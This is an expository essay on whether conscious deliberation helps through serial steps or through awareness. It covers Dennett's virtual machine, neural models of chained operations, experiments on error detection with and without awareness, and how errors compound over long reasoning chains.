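The experiments on hidden digits, skills and sentences assume that serial steps and awareness might be separable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought they were the same thing, arguing in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the conscious mind is a roughly serial process running on a parallel brain, much as a program runs on a computer. If he was right, it makes little sense to ask whether deliberation helps because of its steps or because people are aware of them.

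### Dennett's virtual machine

A virtual machine exists as a pattern of activity on other hardware. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the console's games will work even though the laptop has no physical console inside it. Dennett thought something similar happens in the brain, which consists of many specialised circuits working at the same time. People learn to make it think more or less one step at a time, although it did not evolve to do so.

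Richard Rorty, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, quotes Dennett's reasons for comparing consciousness to software. Dennett supposed that human consciousness is too recent for evolution to have wired it into the brain, and that children acquire much of it from their culture. He also supposed that consciousness depends on a huge number of small adjustments in the brain, so an anatomist would probably not see it.

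To explain how this began, Dennett told a deliberately speculative story. Our ancestors had learned to ask each other for help. Then someone asked a question when nobody else was there, heard herself, and answered. One part of her brain had information that another part needed, but no pathway inside the brain connected them, so the question went out through her mouth and back in through her ears. Later, people learned to talk to themselves silently. Self-directed speech is like a transformer's reasoning tokens in that the system's output becomes its input.

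Dennett claimed that anything with a virtual machine of this kind as its control system is conscious because it has one. The claim has to be about the process that people run by prompting, questioning and reminding themselves, since some serial processes in the brain happen without awareness. Readers, for example, work out the structure of a sentence in steps that each depend on earlier ones, and never notice them. The restricted claim implies that people cannot deliberate through a new chain of steps without awareness, so a convincing case of someone doing this without awareness would count against it.

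Dennett later put less weight on serial order. In 2001, in the same journal issue as Dehaene and Naccache's workspace article, he compared consciousness to fame. On this account, a content is conscious if it has enough influence in the brain for long enough. He welcomed global availability but warned against treating it as the cause of consciousness, because he thought it was consciousness itself.

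By the time of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett had also changed his mind about neurons, according to Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind. He had explained the mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler parts, down to parts that only report whether a spot is white. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon and others persuaded him that neurons are living cells with needs of their own, and that this affects how they work. But he still described consciousness as a serial machine, and wrote that thoughts pass through a bottleneck "not quite in single file".

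In the brain, one circuit recognises digits and another compares quantities, so no single circuit could do a whole sum, and something has to pass results between them in the right order. The blog's author objects that simulating a serial computer on a parallel one is pointless because one could use a single processor instead, which would be true if the processors were all alike.

### How parallel neurons could take serial steps

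Alan Turing modelled his 1936 machine on a person doing a calculation. The machine reads one symbol at a time, and Turing wrote that it is, "so to speak", directly aware of only that symbol. Dehaene's lecture slides, *Putting neurons in culture*, list the assumptions about the mind behind this model: only one object is in awareness at a time, a small stock of elementary operations runs without awareness, and people do everything else by consciously carrying out a series of these operations.

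Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, propose how neurons could do this. They borrow the idea of a production, a rule that consists of a condition and an action, from earlier computer models of reasoning. Many productions compete at once. When someone has to add two to a 4 and compare the result with five, the process would go like this:

1. Neurons that respond to the 4, and others that hold the instruction in memory, send evidence to all the competing productions. The production for adding two receives the most.
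2. Its activity reaches a threshold and suppresses its rivals. The result, 6, goes out to many parts of the brain and into memory.
3. Because memory now contains a 6 and a record that the addition is done, the production for comparing receives the most evidence. It wins the next round, and "larger" goes out to the areas that control the hand.

The threshold keeps noise from building up. In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that in a long calculation, later steps amplify the errors of earlier ones. The threshold settles each result before the next step begins, but when the wrong result wins, the next step receives it at full strength.

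Zylberberg and colleagues estimate that each round takes 100 to 250 milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per neural step, a round has time for 20 to 50 steps. So the serial machine does not let the brain take more steps per second. Its advantage must be that it can connect operations in an order the brain has no ready-made pathway for, which is closer to what the access view claims.

Some evidence for such a process comes from an experiment that Zylberberg and colleagues describe, in which trained monkeys had to follow a curve on a screen to a red or green marker, then find a disc of the same colour. The second operation depended on the result of the first. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the picture after 41 milliseconds. They responded more strongly to the correct curve after 192 milliseconds and to the correct disc after 435. The gap of about 240 milliseconds between the two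 operations fits the proposed speed.

This is awkward for Dennett, because monkeys can't talk to themselves. He could reply that human trainers installed the program, but then self-directed speech is only one way to make a brain work serially. Zylberberg and colleagues say other primates have rudiments of the same architecture, and speculate that it is especially developed in people.

Their proposal was mostly conceptual. An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers could do two independent tasks in a row but could not pass a result from one to the other. In *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues (2013) added circuits that can store a value under a name (as in x = 5), retrieve it, and check whether two names have the same value. They demonstrated the device on simplified arithmetic and on problems about rearranging blocks.

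### The central bottleneck

If the brain can run only one round at a time, two quick tasks should interfere with each other even when they have nothing in common. They do, and psychologists call the delay the psychological refractory period. In one experiment from Dehaene's slides, participants compared a number with 45, responding with the right hand, and judged the pitch of a tone, responding with the left. The tone came between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds after the number. The shorter the interval, the longer participants took to respond to the tone.

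The usual explanation divides each task into perception (P), a central decision (C) and movement (M), and assumes that only the decisions have to wait for each other. If the second stimulus appears s milliseconds after the first, the response time to it is

RT₂ = max(P₁ + C₁ − s, P₂) + C₂ + M₂.

Suppose every stage takes 200 milliseconds, so either task alone takes 600. If both stimuli appear at once, the second decision cannot start until the first ends, at 400 milliseconds, and the second response comes at 800. If the second stimulus appears 300 milliseconds after the first, its decision does not have to wait, and the second response takes the normal 600.

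The explanation also predicts that making the second stimulus harder to read need not delay the response to it. Suppose the second stimulus is the word "seven", which takes 100 milliseconds longer to read than the digit 7. When both stimuli appear at once, the second response should still come at 800 milliseconds, because the person finishes reading before the second decision can begin. The psychologist Harold Pashler used this kind of reasoning in 1984 to conclude that perception and movement can run in parallel with another task and that only the central stage is serial.

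The bottleneck is closely connected with awareness. When the second stimulus is brief and followed by a mask, people often fail to see it if they are still busy with the first, an effect called the attentional blink. When there is no mask, they respond late but don't notice the delay. Zylberberg and colleagues infer that serial processing and the ability to report are directly related. That fits Dennett's view that the two are the same, but it would also fit if the bottleneck were only the route into awareness.

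Decision-making can be partly parallel and partly serial. *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition* describes an experiment in which people made two decisions about the same display of dots. For about the first 0.1 seconds, they took in evidence for both decisions at once. After that, the brain used the evidence for one decision at a time, switching between the two and storing evidence it could not yet use.

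### The cost of passing on a result

Neither task in these experiments needs the other's result. Fan and colleagues found that people are even slower when the second task needs the result of the first.

In Sackur and Dehaene's task with visible digits, participants took 85 milliseconds longer and made 4.3 per cent more mistakes when they had to add or subtract two before comparing the result with five than when they only had to compare (Chateau-Laurent, 2020, *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*). These figures are approximate because Chateau-Laurent's analysis of the data did not exactly match the published one.

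The extra 85 milliseconds is less than the 100 to 250 a whole round should take, probably because the comparison starts on the raw digit before the arithmetic has finished. Another of Sackur and Dehaene's experiments shows the comparison switching from the digit to the result. One digit served as a hint for a second digit, which participants had to compare with five. If the second digit came soon after the first, they were faster when both digits were on the same side of five. If it came later, they were faster when the second digit was on the same side of five as the result of the arithmetic.

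Memorization could also make the chain look easier than it is. The experiment used only four digits, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and adding two to 8 gave 2 so that every result was one of the four. Participants did the same task for a whole block of trials, so in the addition blocks they could have learned that 4 and 6 mean "larger" and 2 and 8 mean "smaller", and answered in one step. But if they had fully learned this, they should also have managed the combined task when the digits were hidden, and they did not.

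### Models that chain operations

*A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill) presents a model that does this task with simulated neurons. Separate groups of neurons handle vision, addition, subtraction, comparison and response. A router selects which group may write to the workspace and which may read from it, based on the task and the router's last action. To add and then compare, the router brings the digit into the workspace and sends it to the addition group, then brings back the result and sends it to the comparison group, and finally sends the answer to the response group.

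The table compares the model with people, using figures from Chateau-Laurent's thesis. Each is a difference between median response times in milliseconds.

| What makes the response slower | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting before comparing | 85 | 94 |
| Comparing 4 or 6 with five, instead of 2 or 8 | 36 | 15 |
| The result and the digit being on opposite sides of five | 20 | 14 |

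Chateau-Laurent adjusted the model's settings to fit these response times, which makes the match less impressive. He also added a direct connection from the seeing group to the comparing group so that the raw digit would interfere, as it does in people. The model's errors did not follow the human pattern, even though he also adjusted the settings to fit them. He had to exclude three of the 30 simulated participants because they never got the subtraction task right.

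The model can sustain much longer chains than this task requires. Its largest version added one 50 times in a row and reported the right total in 82 per cent of trials. This does not show that chaining needs awareness, because Chateau-Laurent gave the model no other way to pass a result to a chosen group and did not test it on hidden digits. He also set phenomenal consciousness aside. Under his model, each conscious result should produce one large electrical wave at the scalp. By his reckoning, the proposal of Zylberberg and colleagues implies two waves for each step, so this prediction could help to decide between the theories.

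Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, asked whether a workspace makes an artificial network better at chaining. Their network only adds, and it adds by counting. To work out 3 + 2, it puts the 2 into the workspace, runs it three times through a module that adds one, and sends the result to an output module. If w(t) is the content of the workspace at time t, then, roughly,

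w(t) = a × (the digit shown) + b × (w(t − 1) increased by one) + c × (the output module's content).

The router sets a, b and c at each of 20 time steps, and they always add up to one. It learned to turn on the first term once, the second term the right number of times, and then the third. The network got every sum right when the digits were in a simple code, and 90 per cent of them right when the digits were images of handwriting.

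The researchers then trained networks to add some numbers and tested them on others. For example, a network that had learned to add numbers from 1 to 7 had to add 9. The workspace network did better than a standard recurrent network and a transformer in every condition except the one where networks trained on 1 to 7 had to add 8. The internal states of the other two networks hardly changed over the 20 steps, so they had probably memorised answers. The workspace network took longer the more it had to add, as one would expect if it was counting.

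However, the comparison gave the workspace network an advantage, because in the version used for it Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen had built the module that adds one by hand, while the other networks had to learn addition from examples. The transformer did not read back its own answers, so its 20 time steps added width, as filler tokens do, but no depth beyond its three layers. The recurrent network is a fairer rival because it could have carried a running total from step to step, but it memorised instead and did not use the depth it had.

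The test also provides little evidence that broadcasting helps. A module that adds one and feeds its result back to itself could have done the counting without any other module receiving the total. The router receives only the number to add, not the contents of the workspace, so unlike in the human Turing machine, a result cannot determine which operation comes next. The network mainly gained the ability to use one reliable operation repeatedly, which is what deliberation provides according to the serial-depth view.

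### Virtual machines that are not serial

In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley use a wider notion of virtual machine than Dennett's. A computer typically runs many virtual machines at once. While someone types, a word processor lays out the page, a spelling checker looks for mistakes and an operating system divides up the memory. These machines affect each other, and one can explain why a red line appears under a word without mentioning transistors. Sloman and Chrisley hold that events in a virtual machine are real causes, and that some parts may run for a long time without affecting what the computer does.

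They describe the mind as a virtual machine of this sort, with parts that react to the world, parts that deliberate and parts that monitor the rest, all running at the same time. They think a system that classifies its own internal states in terms it has developed itself could have something like private experience. Their account doesn't require the whole system to work one step at a time.

If Sloman and Chrisley are right, calling the mind a virtual machine gives no reason to think consciousness is serial. Their machine also has separate parts for deliberation and self-monitoring, so one could in principle fail while the other kept working. In that case, it makes sense to ask which of them accounts for the benefits of deliberation.

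### A limit or a function

Doing one thing at a time may be a limit of the brain with no benefit of its own. The refractory period delays a response to a tone because the person is still thinking about an unrelated number, and she gains nothing from the delay. But when one step needs another's result, any machine has to do them in order, even one without a bottleneck.

Zylberberg and colleagues reply that selecting one production at a time reduces noise, and that the large amount of parallel work within each round makes up for the slowness of the serial process. Noise reduction is a good reason to have thresholds, but a brain could apply them to several chains at once. Dennett accepted that many limits of the serial machine are by-products of using the brain for something it did not evolve to do. So the objection succeeds against the idea that the bottleneck itself is useful, but the machine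 may still be useful for passing results between otherwise unconnected circuits.

### Which serial machines would be conscious

A pocket calculator works in series, but few people think it is conscious. Dennett answered this objection in 1991 by arguing that engineers give an ordinary computer efficient internal connections from the start, so it does not need to perceive its own workings. In his account, the brain built its serial machine out of talking, listening and imagining, so people can hear themselves think, using much of the machinery they use to hear other people.

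Dennett also thought the details of the hardware matter. According to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of his later essays, his virtual machine needs the right kind of low-level noise beneath it to produce the right variations. The reviewer points out that an algorithm can include randomness, so this requirement alone would not exclude a computer program.

The first answer deals with the calculator, but it changes the theory. The serial process is now conscious because the system perceives its own steps, and a system could have the steps without perceiving them. Dennett can still say that the steps and the perception of them developed together in people, but he can't say that they are the same thing in every possible machine. This weakens his reason for refusing to choose between steps and awareness. A language model that reads back its reasoning tokens is a harder case than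 the calculator, since it does take in the results of its own steps. It would still need the habits of self-questioning and self-control that Dennett included in his machine.

### Experience that seems parallel

Someone at a concert seems to see the orchestra, hear the music and feel the seat all at once. Dennett replied that people overestimate how much they take in. If you look straight ahead while a friend moves a playing card in from the edge of your vision, you probably won't be able to tell even whether it is red or black until it is quite close to the centre. Another answer comes from Chateau-Laurent's model, in which contents that do not compete, such as the sight and sound of a cat, can occupy the workspace together. A machine that takes one step at a time can therefore still hold several things at each step.

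In Dennett's own theory, the Multiple Drafts model, the brain keeps revising many versions of events in parallel rather than processing them in a simple queue, and there is no central place where they all come together. One of his examples is an illusion in which a red spot flashes and then a green spot flashes beside it. People report one spot that moves and changes colour halfway, although the brain could not have had any information about the green before it appeared. The brain may have delayed the experience until it had edited it, or it may have rewritten the memory afterwards. Dennett thought no evidence could decide between these explanations, and concluded that there is no exact moment at which something becomes conscious.

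This fits poorly with the human Turing machine, in which each result crosses a threshold at a particular time. Dehaene's slides describe an attentional blink experiment in which brain activity for seen and missed stimuli diverged abruptly after about 270 milliseconds. Dennett could accept that finding and still deny that the divergence marks the start of an experience. Either way, the order of steps in a long sum is not in doubt, because the steps are much further apart in time than the two flashes.

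### Whether it is a theory of experience

In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* (1994), Ned Block argues that people use "consciousness" for several different things, and that Dennett's theory is false of some and trivial for the rest. If the theory is about experience, it implies that people owe their experience largely to culture, but a baby presumably feels pain before learning anything from hers. If it is about thinking in words about one's own thoughts, it is trivial, because culture obviously contributes to that.

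Dennett answered that Block had mistaken differences of degree for a difference in kind. In Dennett's view, Block's "experience" is content that is especially rich in detail, and his "access" is how much influence a content has. When critics insisted that he had left out the facts of immediate experience, Dennett replied that immediate experience certainly seems to exist, but that it does not follow that it does. Rorty thought that no direct argument could settle this conflict of intuitions.

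The reply does not address the baby's case. Dennett could say that her pain has less influence than an adult's because she cannot yet dwell on it, describe it or dread the next one. That is plausible as a claim about access, but many people will find it hard to believe that she therefore feels less. The serial machine is more convincing as an account of how people come to use their own thoughts than of why there is something it is like to have them.

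## Whether noticing an error requires awareness of it

A machine that passes each result to the next step also passes on its mistakes. Someone who works out 17 × 24 by adding 10 × 24 and 7 × 24, but gets 148 for 7 × 24 instead of 168, will end up with 388 even if she does the addition correctly. People can rely on long calculations only if they rarely make such errors or usually catch them. Dehaene and Naccache at first included correcting errors among the things people can do only consciously. If they were right, awareness contributes something to deliberation that extra steps alone do not.

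"Noticing an error" can mean several things. Suppose a typist hits the wrong key.

- She registers the error if some process in her brain responds differently from how it would have responded to the right key. Any process that does this is error monitoring.
- She corrects it if she deletes the letter and types the right one.
- She reports it if she can say that she made a mistake, which is the usual test of error awareness.
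- She adjusts if she changes how she types afterwards, for example by slowing down.

A person can know about an error without correcting it, and she can sometimes correct an error without any process having registered it.

### Two signals after an error

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two electrical changes after people make an error. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a sharp negative wave over the front and centre of the head. It begins at about the time of the wrong response and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. Correct responses produce a smaller ERN. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower positive wave further back on the head, about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error.

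Researchers disagree about what the ERN reflects. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, describe three theories. The brain may be comparing the response it made with the one it should have made, detecting a conflict between two active responses, or learning that an action turned out worse than expected. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that all three theories require the brain to have some representation of the correct response.

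The Pe is more closely related to awareness. *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) discusses an experiment in which participants pressed a button as soon as they realised they had made an error. The timing of the Pe was more closely related to this button press than to the error, and the researchers could use the Pe to predict the press before it happened. The Pe may therefore reflect the build-up of evidence that leads a person to recognise an error. Some of it may also come from preparing the report, because it is generally larger when participants have to signal their errors.

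Experimenters sort errors into noticed and unnoticed by asking participants either to press a button whenever they think they have made an error or to judge the accuracy of every response. A participant who does not press the button may have missed the error or may have been unsure.

### Eye movements that people do not notice

Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) studied eye movements in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* because people are usually aware of pressing the wrong button. A circle flashed on one side of a screen, and 15 students had to immediately look to the opposite side. Sudden flashes attract the eyes, so people often look towards the circle first. A second after the circle appeared, a cross showed the students where they should be looking, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had first looked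 the wrong way. The table shows the average results.

| | Correct movements | Reported errors | Unreported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 79.9 per cent | 7.4 per cent | 11.2 per cent |
| Time from the circle to the first movement | 323 ms | 194 ms | 200 ms |
| Time from the error to the correction | – | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| Response time on a correct trial straight after the error | – | 349 ms | 321 ms |

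On the remaining 1.5 per cent of trials, participants reported an error they had not made. They failed to report 60 per cent of their actual errors.

The ERN was clearly present after both reported and unreported errors, and its size did not differ significantly between them. The Pe was much larger after reported errors. The unreported eye movements were slightly shorter, and larger errors usually produce a larger ERN, so if anything the comparison understated the ERN after unreported errors. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that an early process registers errors whether or not people are aware of them, and that only a later process is associated with awareness. They acknowledged that participants may have been briefly aware of some errors and forgotten them before the cross appeared.

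Participants corrected about 97 per cent of their errors, including those they did not report. This is good evidence that people can correct an error without a reportable memory of it, but it is less clear that the brain had to register the error first. On trials with an unreported error, the correction began about 400 milliseconds after the circle appeared, only 77 milliseconds later than a correct movement normally would. The brain may already have been preparing the correct movement when the reflex moved the eyes. The brain also seems to specify voluntary eye movements by where the eyes should end up, so the same command could bring them to the right place whether or not the reflex had moved them first.

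People sometimes start to press the wrong button, stop before completing the movement, and then press the right one. Electrodes on the hand detect these partial errors as a brief burst of activity in the muscle that would have made the wrong press. Ficarella, Rochet and Burle, in *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, report that people correct all of their partial errors but notice few of them. The correction rate is 100% partly by definition, because researchers would have classed a completed wrong press as an ordinary error. An earlier experiment that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe found a clear ERN but no Pe after partial errors, the same pattern as with unreported eye movements.

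### Unreported and unnoticed errors

People may notice an error without reporting it. Shalgi and Deouell gave participants a choice task and, after each response, had them say whether it was right and then bet money on that judgement. When participants had made an error but bet heavily that they were right, their error-related negativity (ERN) was no larger than after correct responses they were sure of. It was largest when they were sure they had made an error, and intermediate when they were unsure.

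Shalgi and Deouell infer that earlier experimenters had found an ERN on "unnoticed" errors because participants had partly noticed many of them. Suppose the ERN measures 10 units after noticed errors and 4 after correct responses and completely unnoticed errors. If people noticed half the errors they failed to report, the average for unreported errors would be 7. Because this is larger than the ERN after correct responses, an experimenter might conclude that the brain registers errors without awareness.

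This explanation accounts well for a smaller ERN on unreported errors, but less well for one as large as on reported errors. In the example, participants would have to notice five out of six unreported errors to bring the average up to 9. If Nieuwenhuis and colleagues' participants had noticed most of their unreported errors, we might expect them to have slowed down a little afterwards, as they did after reported errors, but they did not slow down at all. With only 15 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in ERN size.

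Earlier results are divided. Shalgi and Deouell counted eleven studies, some of them their own, that found an ERN of similar size on reported and unreported errors, and six that found a larger one on reported errors. In five of the eleven, the average ERN was larger on reported errors, but the difference was not significant. Brain imaging results are also mixed. *Neural mechanisms involved in error processing* (2005) found equal activity for both kinds of error in the anterior cingulate, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes that probably produces the ERN. Catherine Orr and Robert Hester later pooled data from 56 people, including the participants in that study, and found greater activity on noticed errors.

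Another possible explanation for the missing ERN on confident errors is that the person misread the stimulus. If she responds to what she thinks she saw, she has no correct response in mind to compare with her own. She will be confident and wrong, and no monitor could detect the error from the information she has. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier experiment with faint letters. It is weaker against Shalgi and Deouell, who used objects that were easy to see, though people in a hurry can misread those too.

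The betting experiment shows that researchers should not assume that every unreported error went unnoticed, but it does not rule out that the brain sometimes registers errors without awareness. Asking people to bet on whether they had looked the wrong way would be a better test, because they clearly know the correct response in that task.

### Errors about seen and unseen digits

People can fail to notice an error because they miss their own action or because they did not know the right response. Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013) studied an extreme version of the second case in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*. As in the masking study that Dehaene reviews, participants compared a briefly flashed digit with five, and the delay before the mask varied. They then said whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought their response was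 wrong. Each of the two experiments had usable data from 13 people.

Participants sometimes saw a digit and sometimes missed it at the same masking delay, so Charles and colleagues could compare seen and unseen trials with identical displays. The ERN appeared only when participants had seen the digit, however strong the mask was. When they had not seen it, they could still guess better than chance whether their response had been wrong.

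Participants may have guessed which of their responses were wrong without comparing them with the right ones. Charles and colleagues propose that people have an all-or-none process that evaluates each response when they have seen the digit, and a separate, statistical sense of confidence that works when they haven't. Suppose a person gets noisy evidence about whether a digit is large or small, and it leads her to the right response 69 per cent of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve and she calls a response an error whenever the evidence is within half a standard deviation of evenly balanced, she will call 49 per cent of her wrong responses errors, but only 28 per cent of her right ones. Her guesses are informative even though she has only judged how weak the evidence was.

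Charles (2014) found further evidence for this account, in which a fast unconscious route can produce a response, a slower conscious route works out the intended one, and the brain detects an error when the two differ. Brain activity indicated which hand a participant had used whether or not she had seen the digit, but it indicated which hand she should have used, and whether her response was correct, only when she had seen the digit.

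In his lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) still lists error detection among the processes that can happen unconsciously. The above-chance guesses support this in a weak sense. But those experiments tested awareness of the digit, so they do not contradict the eye-movement experiments, in which people knew what they should do but did not notice what they had done. As in other masking experiments, the brain's response to the digit may also have been weaker on trials where people did not see it, even though the display was the same.

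### Knowing that a response is wrong without knowing the right one

If the ERN depends on a representation of the correct response, people who have another way to detect an error should be able to become aware of it without an ERN. Dumsky and colleagues tested this with rows of seven letters. Participants pressed one of three keys to identify the middle letter and ignored the six identical letters around it. The surrounding letters always belonged to a different key from the middle letter, so pressing their key was always an error, and participants knew this. On a third of trials, a mask appeared in place of the middle letter. Participants could not know the correct response on these trials, but they could still tell that they had made an error if they pressed the key for the surrounding letters.

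The main analysis included 21 of the 33 people tested. When the middle letter was missing, these participants reported 81.6 per cent of the errors in which they had responded to the surrounding letters, about the same as the 84 per cent they reported when the middle letter was visible. After pressing either of the other keys, they sensibly said they were unsure 93 per cent of the time.

The errors participants reported on trials without a middle letter produced a clear Pe but no detectable ERN. The ERN result depends somewhat on the baseline. Because these trials had no correct responses, Dumsky and colleagues compared the errors with correct responses from other trials. When the baseline was trials that showed the middle letter for 133 milliseconds, the difference was close to zero. When it was 250-millisecond trials, there was a small but significant difference in the direction of an ERN,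 which the researchers attribute to the longer display. A direct test of whether the two signals changed differently across conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

Twelve excluded participants reported fewer than 40 per cent of these errors, although they were about as good as the others at detecting errors when the middle letter was visible. They may have relied on knowing the correct response, and either missed what they had pressed or failed to apply the rule. So people can recognise an error by inference, but many do not, even when told the rule.

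### What people do after an error

Psychologists have often thought that people slow down after an error because they notice it and decide to be more careful. The eye-movement experiment seems to support this, because participants slowed down only after errors they reported.

However, the procedure could explain some of the slowing. Participants had to press the space bar when they noticed an error, and the press made the next trial start sooner. Pressing a key and having less time to get ready could both delay the next eye movement, whether or not the person had decided to take more care. The result would be more convincing if participants had made a similar key press after every trial.

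Typing provides evidence that people can slow down after an error without reporting it. In an experiment that Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published in 2010, skilled typists copied words while a program occasionally changed what appeared on the screen, correcting some of their errors and inserting errors into words they had typed correctly. When asked about errors, the typists took credit for the words the program had corrected and blamed themselves for the errors it had inserted. Yet their typing slowed after real errors, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones.

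Some process that controls typing must therefore respond to the keystrokes, regardless of what the typist believes. This fits Logan and Crump's two-loop theory of typing, if the inner loop monitors the keystrokes and the outer loop checks the screen. But the typists may have felt a wrong keystroke for a moment, then seen a correct word and decided they had been mistaken. In that case, they were briefly aware of the error before they slowed down, even though their later report did not reflect it. The experiment shows that slowing does not depend on what typists finally believe, but it does not show that they never noticed the error.

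It is also doubtful that the typists had changed their strategy. A typist might slow down because the wrong keystroke disrupted the next one, without planning to be more careful. A change of strategy would have to last longer or suit the particular error, as when someone who keeps typing "teh" decides to watch for it. Neither the typing experiment nor the eye-movement experiment shows people making such a change after errors they had not noticed.

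People may need less awareness to correct an error than some theories of language assume. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that people monitor their speech much as they listen to other people's, and that they must become aware of an error before correcting it. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) contrasts his account with models in which the brain predicts how a word should sound and feel, then adjusts the speech movements when the result differs. These adjustments require no explicit knowledge of language and much less awareness. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* argues that people can also repair typing errors without awareness. It notes that earlier evidence for unconscious correction came from simple tasks such as eye movements, which people do not normally control consciously.

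### Slips of action and errors in reasoning

Most of these experiments are about slips, errors people make despite having the information they need to respond correctly. Shalgi and Deouell distinguish slips from mistakes, in which the person lacks necessary information or does not know the right method. Hitting the wrong key in a familiar word is a slip, while misspelling a word one has never learned is a mistake. The same lack of knowledge makes a mistake hard for the person to detect.

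Experimenters can confuse unnoticed slips with misperceived stimuli. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, had 14 students press a key when a face matched the one before it and hold back when its expression differed. To produce unnoticed errors, they used expressions halfway between neutral and fearful. These errors produced no error positivity (Pe). But a person who mistakes a half-fearful face for a neutral one has no reason to think she has made an error, so this result is weak evidence about whether people can notice a slip without awareness.

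Many errors in reasoning fall somewhere between slips and mistakes. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem has everything she needs to work out the right answer, but until she does, she has nothing in mind to compare with the wrong one. A fast comparison like the one thought to produce the ERN therefore couldn't detect her error. She can still discover it by checking whether the two prices add up to the right total. This is more like what Dumsky and colleagues' participants did when they recognised a wrong response by applying a rule, and in both cases the person is aware of the error.

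Nozari describes a study in which people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often said that a word they had used was wrong without offering a replacement. They did this more often after errors of meaning (38 per cent) than after errors of sound (8 per cent), and they rejected words faster than they repaired them. So detecting an error does not always require knowing the correct answer, even outside a laboratory task with an explicit rule. But these people said the word was wrong, so they were aware of the error too.

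*Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to testing unconscious error detection in problem-solving. Twenty students saw the rearranged parts of a Chinese character and decided whether the parts could form a real character, much as an English speaker might turn "oxmia" into "axiom". In half of the 264 problems, one part had an extra or missing stroke, so the parts could not form a real character. Participants sometimes said yes to such a problem and then indicated that they had formed the intact character, which the researchers took to mean that they had not noticed the flaw.

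When participants accepted flawed problems, the scalp signal between 300 and 400 milliseconds after the problem appeared was more negative than when they rejected flawed problems or accepted intact ones. Between 900 and 1,200 milliseconds, rejected problems produced a larger positive wave. Yin and colleagues interpret the earlier signal as unconscious detection of the error and the later one as conscious recognition.

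The timing makes this interpretation doubtful. Participants took about 1.4 seconds to accept a flawed problem, so the early signal came roughly a second before they made any error. At best, it shows that the brain registered the flaw in the problem. But then the signal should also appear for flaws that participants noticed, and it was weaker for those. It could instead reflect something that made people more likely to miss the flaw, such as difficulty reading that character. The experimenters also didn't ask how sure participants were, so some may have accepted a character they had doubts about.

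A better test would adapt the typing experiment to arithmetic. People could type each intermediate result of a sum while a program occasionally corrected a wrong one. If they slowed down on the step after a corrected miscalculation but insisted they had made no mistake, some process would have detected an error in reasoning that they could not report. The experimenters would have to separate miscalculations from typing slips, for example by asking people to say each result aloud before typing it.

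So far, the best evidence that people can respond to errors without awareness is for correction, and it comes from practised movements. The eye-movement results are fair evidence that the brain can also register a slip that the person does not notice, though the betting experiment leaves some doubt. Typists can slow down after an error they deny having made, but no experiment here shows people changing their strategy because of an error they were never aware of. People can report errors on unseen digits more accurately than chance, but they are guessing and are not aware of a particular error. None of this evidence shows that someone can catch a wrong step in a new line of reasoning without becoming aware of it, so the access view's claim about errors in deliberation remains largely untested.

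## How long chains of reasoning are kept correct

Every step in a chain of reasoning can introduce an error. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. If it also catches and repairs nine errors in ten, that rises to about 90 per cent. More steps are therefore of limited use to a system that cannot control its errors, and proponents of the serial-depth view have to explain where that control comes from.

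### How errors compound

Let e be the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that the check repairs, and N the number of steps. Then

P(all N steps right) = [1 − e(1 − c)]^N.

If each step has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01), a chain of 100 steps (N = 100) has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 chance of being correct. A check that corrects 90% of errors (c = 0.9) raises this to 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that without the check, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. With the check, it falls below one half at about 690 steps.

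The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every repair is perfect and that there are no false alarms. The last assumption matters because right results outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even rare false alarms can cancel out the repairs. If the check also replaces 1 per cent of right results with wrong ones, the chance of completing 100 steps falls to 33 per cent, which is worse than having no check.

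When errors are not independent, a chain can be more or less likely to come out right than its average error rate suggests. If half of all chains have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2 per cent per step, the average rate is still 1 per cent, but 57 per cent of chains come out right because the errors are concentrated in fewer chains. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests language models on long series of dependent software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the individual tasks, so if its failures were independent, it would complete about 35 per cent of series of 20 tasks. It completed 72.7 per cent of these series, partly because the test does not recheck every earlier result.

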